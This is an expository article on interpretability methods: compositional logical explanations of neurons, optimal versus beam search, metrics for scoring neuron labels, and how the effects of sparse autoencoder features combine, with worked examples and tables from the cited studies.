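| Concepts with related meanings | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
| Concepts that only look alike | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
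| One concept except where another is present | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Unrelated concepts (polysemantic) | 40 | badlands OR conifer forest OR slot machine |

Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, a feature BRODEN has no label for. Someone who read only the formula would probably call this neuron polysemantic. The 31% therefore depends on how well the inspectors spotted a shared property in the pictures.

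The explanation found for a neuron also depends on which of its activations researchers examine. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a formula in each. One neuron responded to streets in all five ranges, but in more specific settings as the activation grew. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers counted a neuron as polysemantic unless its concepts were related across all five ranges, and judged about 85% of 128 neurons polysemantic. This test is much stricter than looking only at the strongest activations, and they stress that the judgement is subjective.

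### Shortcuts in a language model

The second experiment used natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Mu and Andreas examined the last hidden layer of a network trained on 570,000 sentence pairs. They used 10,000 other pairs as the probe dataset and counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

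Their concepts were simple properties of the text: whether the premise or the hypothesis contained a given part of speech or one of the 2,000 most common words, and how many words the two sentences shared. They also added an operator that replaces a word with the five words closest to it in meaning, so that a formula could cover "couch" and similar words.

Many neurons matched crude rules. One was active when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and pushed the network towards "contradiction". Another was active when the sentences shared more than 75% of their words, and favoured "entailment". Several responded to words such as "sleeping" and "nobody", which are common in the dataset's contradictory hypotheses. These rules are shortcuts that often give the right answer on pairs from the same dataset but use little of the sentences' meaning.

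A high IoU did not guarantee a useful explanation. Mu and Andreas listed one neuron as unclear even though its formula scored 0.586. The formula required a noun in the premise and excluded three words from the hypothesis. Most pairs meet these conditions, so the formula would fit almost any neuron that is active most of the time.

### Why the link with accuracy reverses

For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. This accuracy tended to rise with the neuron's IoU in the scene classifier (r = 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts) and to fall with it in the language network (r = −0.60, with formulas of up to three).

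The difference probably comes from the concepts available for the formulas. Scenes consist largely of objects and parts, so a neuron that closely matches "bed" or "sink" carries information the classifier needs. Inference requires more than spotting words, so a neuron that a rule about a few words describes accurately is probably responding to a shortcut, and the network will make mistakes where the shortcut fails. The effect of formula length supports this explanation, since longer formulas strengthened the positive correlation for scenes, while the negative correlation in the language network was strongest with short ones.

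IoU therefore measures how well the chosen concepts describe a neuron, whether that neuron is good or bad for the task. The correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and the correlation of −0.60 for 36%. The correlations also don't show that the neurons cause the right or wrong answers. For example, accuracy may be high when a "pool table" neuron is active simply because rooms with pool tables are easy to recognise.

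### Copy-paste examples

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to change the networks' answers. They picked neurons strongly connected to one answer and edited an input to activate or silence them. For example, a neuron that responds to water that is not blue supports the answer "swimming hole". When they made the water in such a picture blue, the network answered "grotto" instead, as did several other scene classifiers. A neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". That edit did not work across the other networks.

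In the language network, Mu and Andreas targeted the neuron for "nobody". The premise described three women preparing a meal, and the network correctly judged that it entailed "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network answered "contradiction", but the correct answer was "neutral".

These examples are stronger evidence than a correlation, because Mu and Andreas used the formula to choose the edit and the answer changed as expected. But an igloo affects many neurons at once, so the change does not isolate the effect of the neuron they chose. They also made the examples by hand and gave no success rate, and they warn against treating the explanations as causal proof.

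### Where beam search fails

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates early. Suppose a neuron is active at pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are three concepts: X covers pixels 1, 2, 3 and 5, P covers 1 and 2, and Q covers 3 and 4.

| Formula | Pixels marked | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| P | 1, 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Q | 3, 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
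| X OR Q | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| P OR Q | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 = 1 |

A beam of one keeps only X after the first step. The best extension of X is X OR Q, which scores 0.8. The search never tests P OR Q, which fits perfectly, because it has already dropped P and Q. Adding a third concept does not help, since neither P nor Q can remove pixel 5 without removing pixels that the neuron responds to. A beam of two would have kept P or Q as well and found the right formula, but with a thousand concepts a beam of ten can fail in the same way.

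La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the highest IoU among the formulas it allows. It rests on another way of writing the score:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{I}{|M| + E}$$

|M| is the number of pixels where the neuron is active, I is the number of those pixels that the formula marks, and E is the number of other pixels it marks. For X, |M| = 4, I = 3 and E = 1, which gives 3/5.

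These numbers limit the IoU of any extension of X. With OR, pixel 5 stays marked, so E is at least 1 and the IoU is at most 4/5. With AND NOT, pixel 5 also stays, because no other concept covers it, and I is at most 3, so the limit is 3/5. With AND, at most two of the neuron's pixels remain, because P and Q each cover only two, so the limit is 2/4. The upper bound for any extension of X is the largest of these limits, 0.8.

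P and Q do not overlap, and neither marks a pixel outside the neuron's mask. We can therefore tell from their sizes alone that P OR Q scores 4/4, or 1, and the best formula must score at least this much. Formulas built on X can score at most 0.8, so the search can discard them all without computing their masks.

With real images the bounds are looser, and the algorithm tightens them in stages. It starts with rough bounds calculated from totals over the whole dataset and explores the formulas with the highest upper bounds first. Before extending a formula, it calculates a more precise bound image by image. Whenever the best lower bound rises, the algorithm drops all candidates whose upper bounds fall below that value. Once no candidates are left, no discarded formula can beat the best one found.

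For a ResNet-18 with BRODEN labels and formulas of up to three concepts, the algorithm estimated bounds for about 128 million candidates per neuron but computed the exact IoU of only 47 on average. This took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search with a beam of five. The guarantee covers formulas that add one concept at a time and use each concept once. The search excludes formulas such as (A AND B) OR (C AND D).

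### Small gains in score, large changes in meaning

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the optimal formulas with those from a beam of five in three scene classifiers. The IoU columns below give averages over only those neurons for which the two searches disagreed:

| Network | Beam results not optimal | IoU, beam search | IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
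| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The percentages include ties, in which both formulas have the same IoU but connect the same concepts differently. Ties make up 17% of the disagreements in ResNet, 2% in AlexNet and 27% in DenseNet. Mu and Andreas used a beam of ten, which would probably miss fewer of the best short formulas. Beam search therefore comes close to the highest score, and La Rosa and Gilpin's result hardly affects the averages in earlier work.

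It matters more for what people conclude about particular neurons. These four are from the ResNet:

| Neuron | Beam search | IoU | Optimal search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony OR control tower OR dinette | 0.088 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony | 0.100 |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.044 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.047 |
| 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.045 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.051 |
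| 91 | (pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky | 0.061 | (pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent | 0.061 |

Judging by the formula that beam search finds, neuron 39 looks like a bedding detector. The optimal formula adds pool tables and swimming pools, so someone reading it might well call the neuron polysemantic. Neuron 56 changes in the opposite direction, from a mixture of dining tables and lamps under beam search to dining furniture under the optimal formula.

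The meaning can change so much because all of these scores are low. Two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.05 share about 10% of their pixels, so two formulas can match different tenths of a neuron's activity and get almost the same score. The optimal formula is the best of many poor descriptions, and a lead of 0.003 is little reason to believe it over the runner-up.

The two formulas for neuron 91 have the same score for another reason. "Pasture" is a scene label that covers the whole picture, including the sky, so excluding the sky changes its mask. A pixel that shows a tent presumably does not also show sky, so the exclusion does not change the mask for tents. The data give no evidence that the neuron responds to tents only when no sky is visible, although the beam result might suggest it.

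### Replacing human annotations

For images, the method needs a dataset in which people have outlined every concept, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. Few such datasets exist, and a formula can contain only the concepts they label. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human outlines with masks from a segmentation model that accepts any list of concept names. The user writes the list, the model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on it, and a beam search builds formulas from the resulting masks. Users can supply separate lists for objects, parts and colours, so a pixel can have a label from each.

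On scene images that also had human outlines, the new masks and the outlines gave similar scores. In the range of strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the new masks and 0.070 with the human outlines. These figures measure agreement with different sets of masks, so the higher one does not mean that the explanations are more accurate. In that range, the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", but others came from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

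The method is most useful where no suitable outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on a network that identifies bird species. When they used human-labelled scene images instead of bird pictures, one neuron matched "pool table", a concept irrelevant to birds, with an IoU of 0.328, which is high for this work. With bird pictures and a list of species, colours and body parts, the formulas used concepts that matter for the task. In a study with 100 participants, these formulas received an average relevance rating of 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for the formulas from scene images.

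Users can also revise the list of concepts after looking at the results. One neuron in the scene classifier first matched "trade name" and similar terms. Its pictures showed shop windows, so La Rosa and Gilpin added concepts for shops, and the IoU rose. The search may still leave a new concept out of the formula, but each concept added on the basis of the neuron's pictures gives the search another chance to fit those same pictures. Testing the revised formula on new images would show whether the improvement is real.

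*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) avoids outlines by treating each neuron as a classifier of whole inputs. It looks for the formula with the highest AUC, which is the probability that a random input satisfying the formula activates the neuron more strongly than a random input that does not. This works with only a label for each input and without an activation threshold, but it does not test where in the picture the neuron responds.

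### Whether the neuron combines anything

The main objection to all these methods is that the researcher's search combines the concepts. It joins labels with AND, OR and NOT, and would do the same for a neuron whose activity has nothing to do with those concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin note that without a limit on formula length, the highest possible IoU would approach 1. A well-fitting formula is therefore not evidence that the network builds its response from parts.

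Formulas joined by OR are the weakest evidence, and La Rosa and colleagues found that most three-concept formulas are of this kind. For example, the ten-concept formula for the neuron for badlands, conifer forests and slot machines adds junkyards, arcade machines, cows and car interiors, among others, and raises the IoU from 0.072 to 0.081. This formula may just list things that happen to activate the neuron. When La Rosa and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, it still returned formulas, typically unions of common colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". The same formulas appeared for most of the weakest activations in a trained ResNet.

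AND and AND NOT are more informative because they describe how one concept changes the response to another. But a neuron that fits "water but not blue" may still be a template for muddy ponds, just as a unit that fits "blue and square" may be a template for blue squares. The formula describes only the neuron's output, so finding separate signals for water and blue requires studying the earlier layers, which Mu and Andreas left for future work.

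Formulas can also be tested on combinations of concepts that are missing from the dataset. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas have the same IoU because no picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. For such a picture, the first formula predicts that the neuron stays inactive, and the second predicts that it responds. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first implies an exception that nobody has observed, but the second formula's prediction is also untested. To find out which is right, a researcher would have to make the missing picture and measure the neuron's response.

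## Testing whether a concept label fits a unit

Researchers have many ways to score a label. Network Dissection and the formula search use IoU. Other methods compute correlations, or show people a unit's strongest inputs and ask whether the label describes them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 such methods into one framework and tested 18 metrics to see which can distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow.

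NeuronEval, a framework from Oikarinen and colleagues, reduces each method to two lists of numbers. One list gives the unit's activation on each input in the probe dataset, and the other records whether the label applies to that input. A metric turns the two lists into a score. Methods differ in their metric, their probe dataset, what they treat as an input (a whole picture, a pixel or a word) and where their labels come from (existing annotations, human raters or another model). Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a label on different data from the data used to find it, because overfitting otherwise inflates the score.

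### Recall, precision and IoU

Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 pictures and a unit fires on the 20 that show a dog. Ten of the dogs are spaniels, and another 20 pictures show cats. Three metrics compare the unit with a label:

- Recall is the share of the pictures activating the unit that carry the label.
- Precision is the share of the pictures carrying the label that activate the unit.
- IoU works as before, with whole pictures in place of pixels.

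Some papers swap the names "recall" and "precision" because they treat the unit as a prediction of the label instead of the label as a prediction of the unit.

| Label | Pictures with the label | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (correct) | 20 | 20 | 20/20 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 |
| pet (too broad) | 40 | 20 | 20/20 = 1 | 20/40 = 0.5 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
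| spaniel (too narrow) | 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1 | 10/20 = 0.5 |

Suppose a unit fires on all dogs and nothing else. The label "dog" has perfect recall, but so does "pet", because it covers every input that activates the unit. "Dog" also has perfect precision, but so does "spaniel", because every spaniel activates the unit. Of the three metrics, only intersection over union (IoU) is highest for "dog" alone.

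### What the most activating inputs leave out

Raters who judge a label from a unit's most activating pictures are measuring a form of recall. For the dog unit, they would see only dogs, never the 20 cats that count against "pet", so they would accept that label every time. Showing them more of the active pictures would not help, because all the evidence against a broad label is in pictures where the unit is inactive.

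The same problem affects the search for separable parts. If a unit fires only on blue squares, raters will accept "blue" just as readily as "square". They would have to see blue circles and red squares to find out whether the unit stands for a colour, a shape or just this combination. The raters who accepted most of Network Dissection's names at conv5 also saw only the images that activated each unit most, so their approval is weak evidence about whether the names were too broad. Fong and Vedaldi had also objected to showing only such images.

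Adding a few random inputs to the top-activating ones rarely exposes a wrong label when the concept is rare. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each label was originally scored on ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts will include it only about 0.5% of the time, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

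Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels with original scores of at least 0.8, using sentences chosen to expose both false positives and false negatives. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall 0.50. Even within this group, a higher original score did not indicate a better label. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) similarly reports much lower scores for such features on random text alone than on a mixture of top-activating and random text.

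### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two kinds of error into tests of the metrics themselves:

1. Take a unit with its correct label and compute the score.
2. For the missing-labels test, delete each positive label with a probability of one half. For the extra-labels test, keep them all and add the label to random other inputs until the number of positives has roughly doubled.
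3. Compute the score again, and count it as lower only if it has fallen by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat this for many units and report the share whose score fell.

For the dog unit, the missing-labels test would leave about ten of the 20 dogs labelled, which has the same effect on the scores as the label "spaniel". The extra-labels test would wrongly label about 20 other pictures, which has the same effect as the label "pet". A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units in both tests.

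The researchers ran the tests on eight groups of real units, with labels from the datasets:

- output neurons of two image classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and one on the scene collection Places365
- hidden neurons of two image classifiers, trained on the same two collections
- two sets of detectors for birds' attributes, such as wing colour
- output neurons of two GPT-2 language models, for the 500 most common words or word pieces

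They also simulated ideal units that match their labels perfectly and fire on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. These are the average results on real units for ten of the metrics:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
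| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Mean activation with the label minus mean without it | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Of the other eight metrics, six failed and two gave inconclusive results. The failures include the AUC used in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, which fell for only 52.8% of units when labels were missing. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU).

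Most failures come from rare concepts. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree, including inputs that have neither. If an ideal unit fires on a share γ of inputs, halving the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by γ/2, and doubling it lowers accuracy by γ. For the dog unit, γ is 0.02, so "spaniel" still has an accuracy of 0.99 and "pet" 0.98. For a concept found in one input in 10,000, accuracy would fall by only 0.00005 and 0.0001, which is negligible. IoU leaves out inputs that have neither, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 in both tests, however rare the concept is.

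Real labelling errors are not random. Labelling a dog unit "pet", for example, adds cats rather than arbitrary pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet with broader and narrower categories from WordNet. All ten metrics in the table got the same verdict as before, although IoU passed the missing-labels test only narrowly, at 91.6%.

The average for IoU also hides a weak result on the output neurons of the Places365 classifier, where IoU fell for only 56.8% of units in the missing-labels test. Halving the labels lowers IoU on average whenever the unit and the label overlap at all, so for the remaining units the expected fall was presumably too small to count or to outweigh chance in a single random draw. The evidence from hidden neurons is weaker because their correct labels are unknown. The researchers used the label with the highest IoU instead, which favours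 IoU in the comparison.

In a further experiment on units with known functions, the researchers paired every unit with every label and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), IoU (0.81), precision (0.80) and recall (0.67). Precision scored this well despite failing the missing-labels test. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations, while IoU counts a unit only as on or off. Adding the same constant to every activation doesn't affect correlation, but it reduced cosine similarity's score almost to zero on one set of units, even though the next layer of a network could easily cancel such a constant.

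### When the right label is not on the list

These results support using IoU to decide which of several labels fits a unit best on a given dataset, as Network Dissection and the formula search do. But the label with the highest IoU may still describe the unit poorly. If the list for the dog unit contained only "pet" and "spaniel", both would score 0.5, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores that "dog" was missing. The tests also start from a correct label and damage it, so they don't establish a minimum IoU for accepting a label found by a search.

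Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, show how much the list of concepts can matter. They scored labels for neurons in two ImageNet classifiers by correlating each neuron's activity with the label's presence across all inputs, using a model to decide which pictures matched each label. On one classifier, a ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.14 for Mu and Andreas's formulas, against 0.24 for the best method with one concept per neuron. The researchers think BRODEN lacks the animal species and other specific concepts these neurons need. In a follow-up with human raters, the best method averaged only 0.19 over 200 neurons from the two classifiers, a correlation that accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Raters' mistakes may have lowered the correlation.

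A small probe dataset adds uncertainty even if the list is complete. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on how far a measured IoU is likely to be from its true value:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here N is the number of inputs that activate the unit, carry the label or both, and δ is the accepted probability that the error exceeds the limit. For "dog", N is only 20, although the dataset has 1,000 pictures. With δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.30. Choosing the best of 1,000 labels requires dividing δ by 1,000, which raises the limit to about 0.51. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller, but a large dataset may still contain little evidence about a rare concept.

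Yan and colleagues also repeat the search on resampled versions of the probe dataset and collect the labels that win most often. They can guarantee a minimum probability that this set contains the right label, but only if that label was among the candidates and fits better than the rest by some margin.

### Whether the network uses the unit

Two networks could contain the same dog unit but use it differently. Later layers might rely on it to recognise dogs in the first network, while all its outgoing weights are zero in the second. Every metric in NeuronEval would give the unit the same score in both networks, because its activations and the concept labels are identical. Intervening on the unit's activation would distinguish the networks, since this could affect the output only in the first. Oikarinen and colleagues limit their framework to the link from input to unit and leave the link from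 unit to output for other work.

Huang and colleagues tested the second link by swapping activations between two runs of GPT-2 XL. For example, they could run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the activation of a supposed "year" neuron, and insert it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

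On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons whose activations correlated well with the concept on the test inputs had a much larger effect. In the first layer, swapping the best-correlated 20% produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. A good fit can therefore help locate neurons that matter, but these tests swapped hundreds of neurons at a time. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

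Labels can score well even when the language model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the features' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. A good average score alone therefore does not show that a model has learned the features or computes with them.

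A feature's role can also differ from the one its label suggests. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that fires on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect on the text, but strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The model apparently uses this feature to keep track of what it has just read, rather than to write "primary" itself. Two recent evaluation methods therefore measure both which inputs activate a feature and how altering it changes the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses both measures to judge a feature's description. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives separate scores for how selectively a feature responds to a concept and for how much more the concept appears in the model's text when the feature is strengthened.

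## Whether the effects of sparse autoencoder features add up

Researchers now mostly attribute concepts in language models to features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than to single neurons. If these features are separable parts of the model, their combined effect on the output should be predictable from their individual effects. The simplest prediction is the sum of those individual effects.

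### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than a layer has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer's two neurons have activations (1, 0) for a text about cats, (0, 1) for cars and (0.6, 0.8) for tulips. The first neuron responds to cats and tulips and the second to cars and tulips, so both are polysemantic. But each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find these directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

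Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this standard form, in which x is the layer's activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The weights w_i and the constant b_i detect feature i. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength f_i. The vector d_i is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises this loss, averaged over many activations:

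$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 2 × tulips, or as 1.2 × cats plus 1.6 × cars. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for tulips alone and 2.8λ for the mixture, so training favours the single feature.

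Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, both for people and for a language model that wrote labels and used them to predict activations. The researchers also changed the model's output by adjusting single features. For example, when they strengthened a feature for addition, the model gave 3 as the result of code that multiplies 1 by 2.

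Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues point out that a combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. This works only if the rest of the model responds correctly to the pair.

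### Measuring departures from a sum

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of features. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that a sum cannot distinguish a text about Starbucks from one that happens to mention a star and coffee, so an ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for Starbucks. PolySAE adds terms for combinations of features to the reconstruction, which improved concept detection by about 8% on average in four language models. But even if features add up perfectly inside a layer, their effects on the output may not, because later layers are nonlinear.

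Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured the effects on the output directly. For each prompt, they followed these steps:

1. Find the 16 most active features at one layer and token.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, and subtract the contributions of the others from the model's activation. Leave the rest unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.
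3. Run the remaining layers and record one number, such as the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms.
4. Repeat this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.
5. Fit a model of the responses on 256 subsets and test it on the other 128.

The first-order model has a constant and one effect for each of the 16 features. The pairwise model also has a term for each of the 120 pairs, which counts only when both features are present. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation that such a model leaves unexplained:

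$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a_r(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(g(S))}$$

Here g(S) is the response when the model keeps the subset S of features, and a_r is the best-fitting approximation to g with terms for up to r features at a time. SAR₁ is 0 if the effects of single features fully explain the response.

Suppose there are only two features, A and B, and the response is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 4 with both:

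| Features kept | Response | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The mean response is 1.5 and the variance is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25)/4 = 2.25. The mean squared error of the additive predictions is 0.25, so SAR₁ is 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. Ma and colleagues' formula also gives 0.25, by squaring the interaction between the features (4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2) and dividing by 16. A pairwise model fits all four responses exactly, so SAR₂ is 0.

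Effects measured one at a time can fail to add up even when SAR is low. The best additive model in the example assigns each feature an effect of 2, the average of its effects with and without the other feature. Testing each feature alone gives an effect of 1 and a prediction of 2 for the pair. Removing each feature from the pair gives an effect of 3 and a prediction of 6. The true response is 4, so the predictions are half and one and a half times the true value, although SAR₁ is only 0.11. A researcher has to test combinations to find the best additive model.

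### How nearly additive the features are

Ma and colleagues applied this procedure to Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, at layers roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. They used six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variation for a typical prompt.

That could be a property of the later layers rather than of the features. As a control, the researchers rotated the 16 contributions into 16 random mixtures with the same total, much as Bau and colleagues had rotated the filters of an image classifier. The activations produced by random subsets have the same average and the same spread in every direction as before, so only the way of dividing them into parts has changed. These are the median SAR₁ values on 100 prompts per task, with the SAE features first and the mixtures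 second:

| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| Identifying an indirect object | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
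| Comparing two numbers | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

The SAE features were closer to additive in all 18 settings. The relative gap was largest in Mistral-7B on tasks that depend on grammar, such as agreement (0.0218 against 0.1196). On number comparison in the same model, the two values were almost equal, and the SAE features were closer to additive than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts.

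Part of this advantage may come from the features' unequal sizes. If one feature supplies nearly all of the activation that matters for a task, the response takes only two values, one with the feature and one without it. An additive model can fit any two values, however nonlinear the later layers are. A rotation divides that feature among many mixtures, so the response passes through intermediate values and the nonlinearity shows up as interaction. Comparing only features of similar size would remove this part of the advantage.

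SAR₁ was lower in late layers than in early ones in eight of nine comparisons, falling, for example, from 0.27 to 0.06 for recalling facts in Mistral-7B. It also fell in eight of nine comparisons for the random mixtures. Late in a model, there is less computation left in which features could interact, and if the remaining computation were linear, SAR₁ would be zero for any choice of parts. SAR₁ also fell in eight of nine settings when Ma and colleagues made the intervention smaller by subtracting only half of each removed contribution.

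An SAE can have low reconstruction error, the standard measure of its quality, and still give features whose effects are hard to combine. In a comparison of six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, predictions of whether a subset of features would raise or lower the response tended to be wrong more often on prompts with a higher SAR₁ (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43). Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often these predictions were wrong.

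### What pairs of features add

To choose between combinations of features, a researcher needs to predict only the order of their responses, not the exact values. Ma and colleagues measure how well a model does this by rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses on subsets left out of the fitting. Single effects alone gave nearly the right order, with an average rank fidelity of 0.9782. Adding pairs raised rank fidelity in all 18 settings, to an average of 0.9959. Predictions were worse when 120 random triples replaced the 120 pairs, so the improvement did not come just from having more terms.

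Predictions from single-feature effects were much less successful in a test of steering, in which researchers add feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that earlier work had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions. Single-feature effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39% and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

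Two differences from the first experiment probably contribute to this. First, the steering features come from 16 different layers, so a change in an early layer can alter how the model processes a change in a later one. Second, the response is a count of correct answers. An answer changes only when one option's score overtakes another's, so the effects on accuracy can be far from additive even if the effects on the scores add up perfectly.

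Adding pairs raised rank fidelity in 10 of the 14 subjects, most of all in chemistry (from 0.32 to 0.71), but lowered it in the others, including law (from 0.51 to 0.42). The pairwise model estimated 137 coefficients from 512 combinations, so it may have overfitted in some subjects. SAR₁ also depended on the number of features. In a smaller version of the steering test, it was 0.26 with 6 features and 0.79 with 20.

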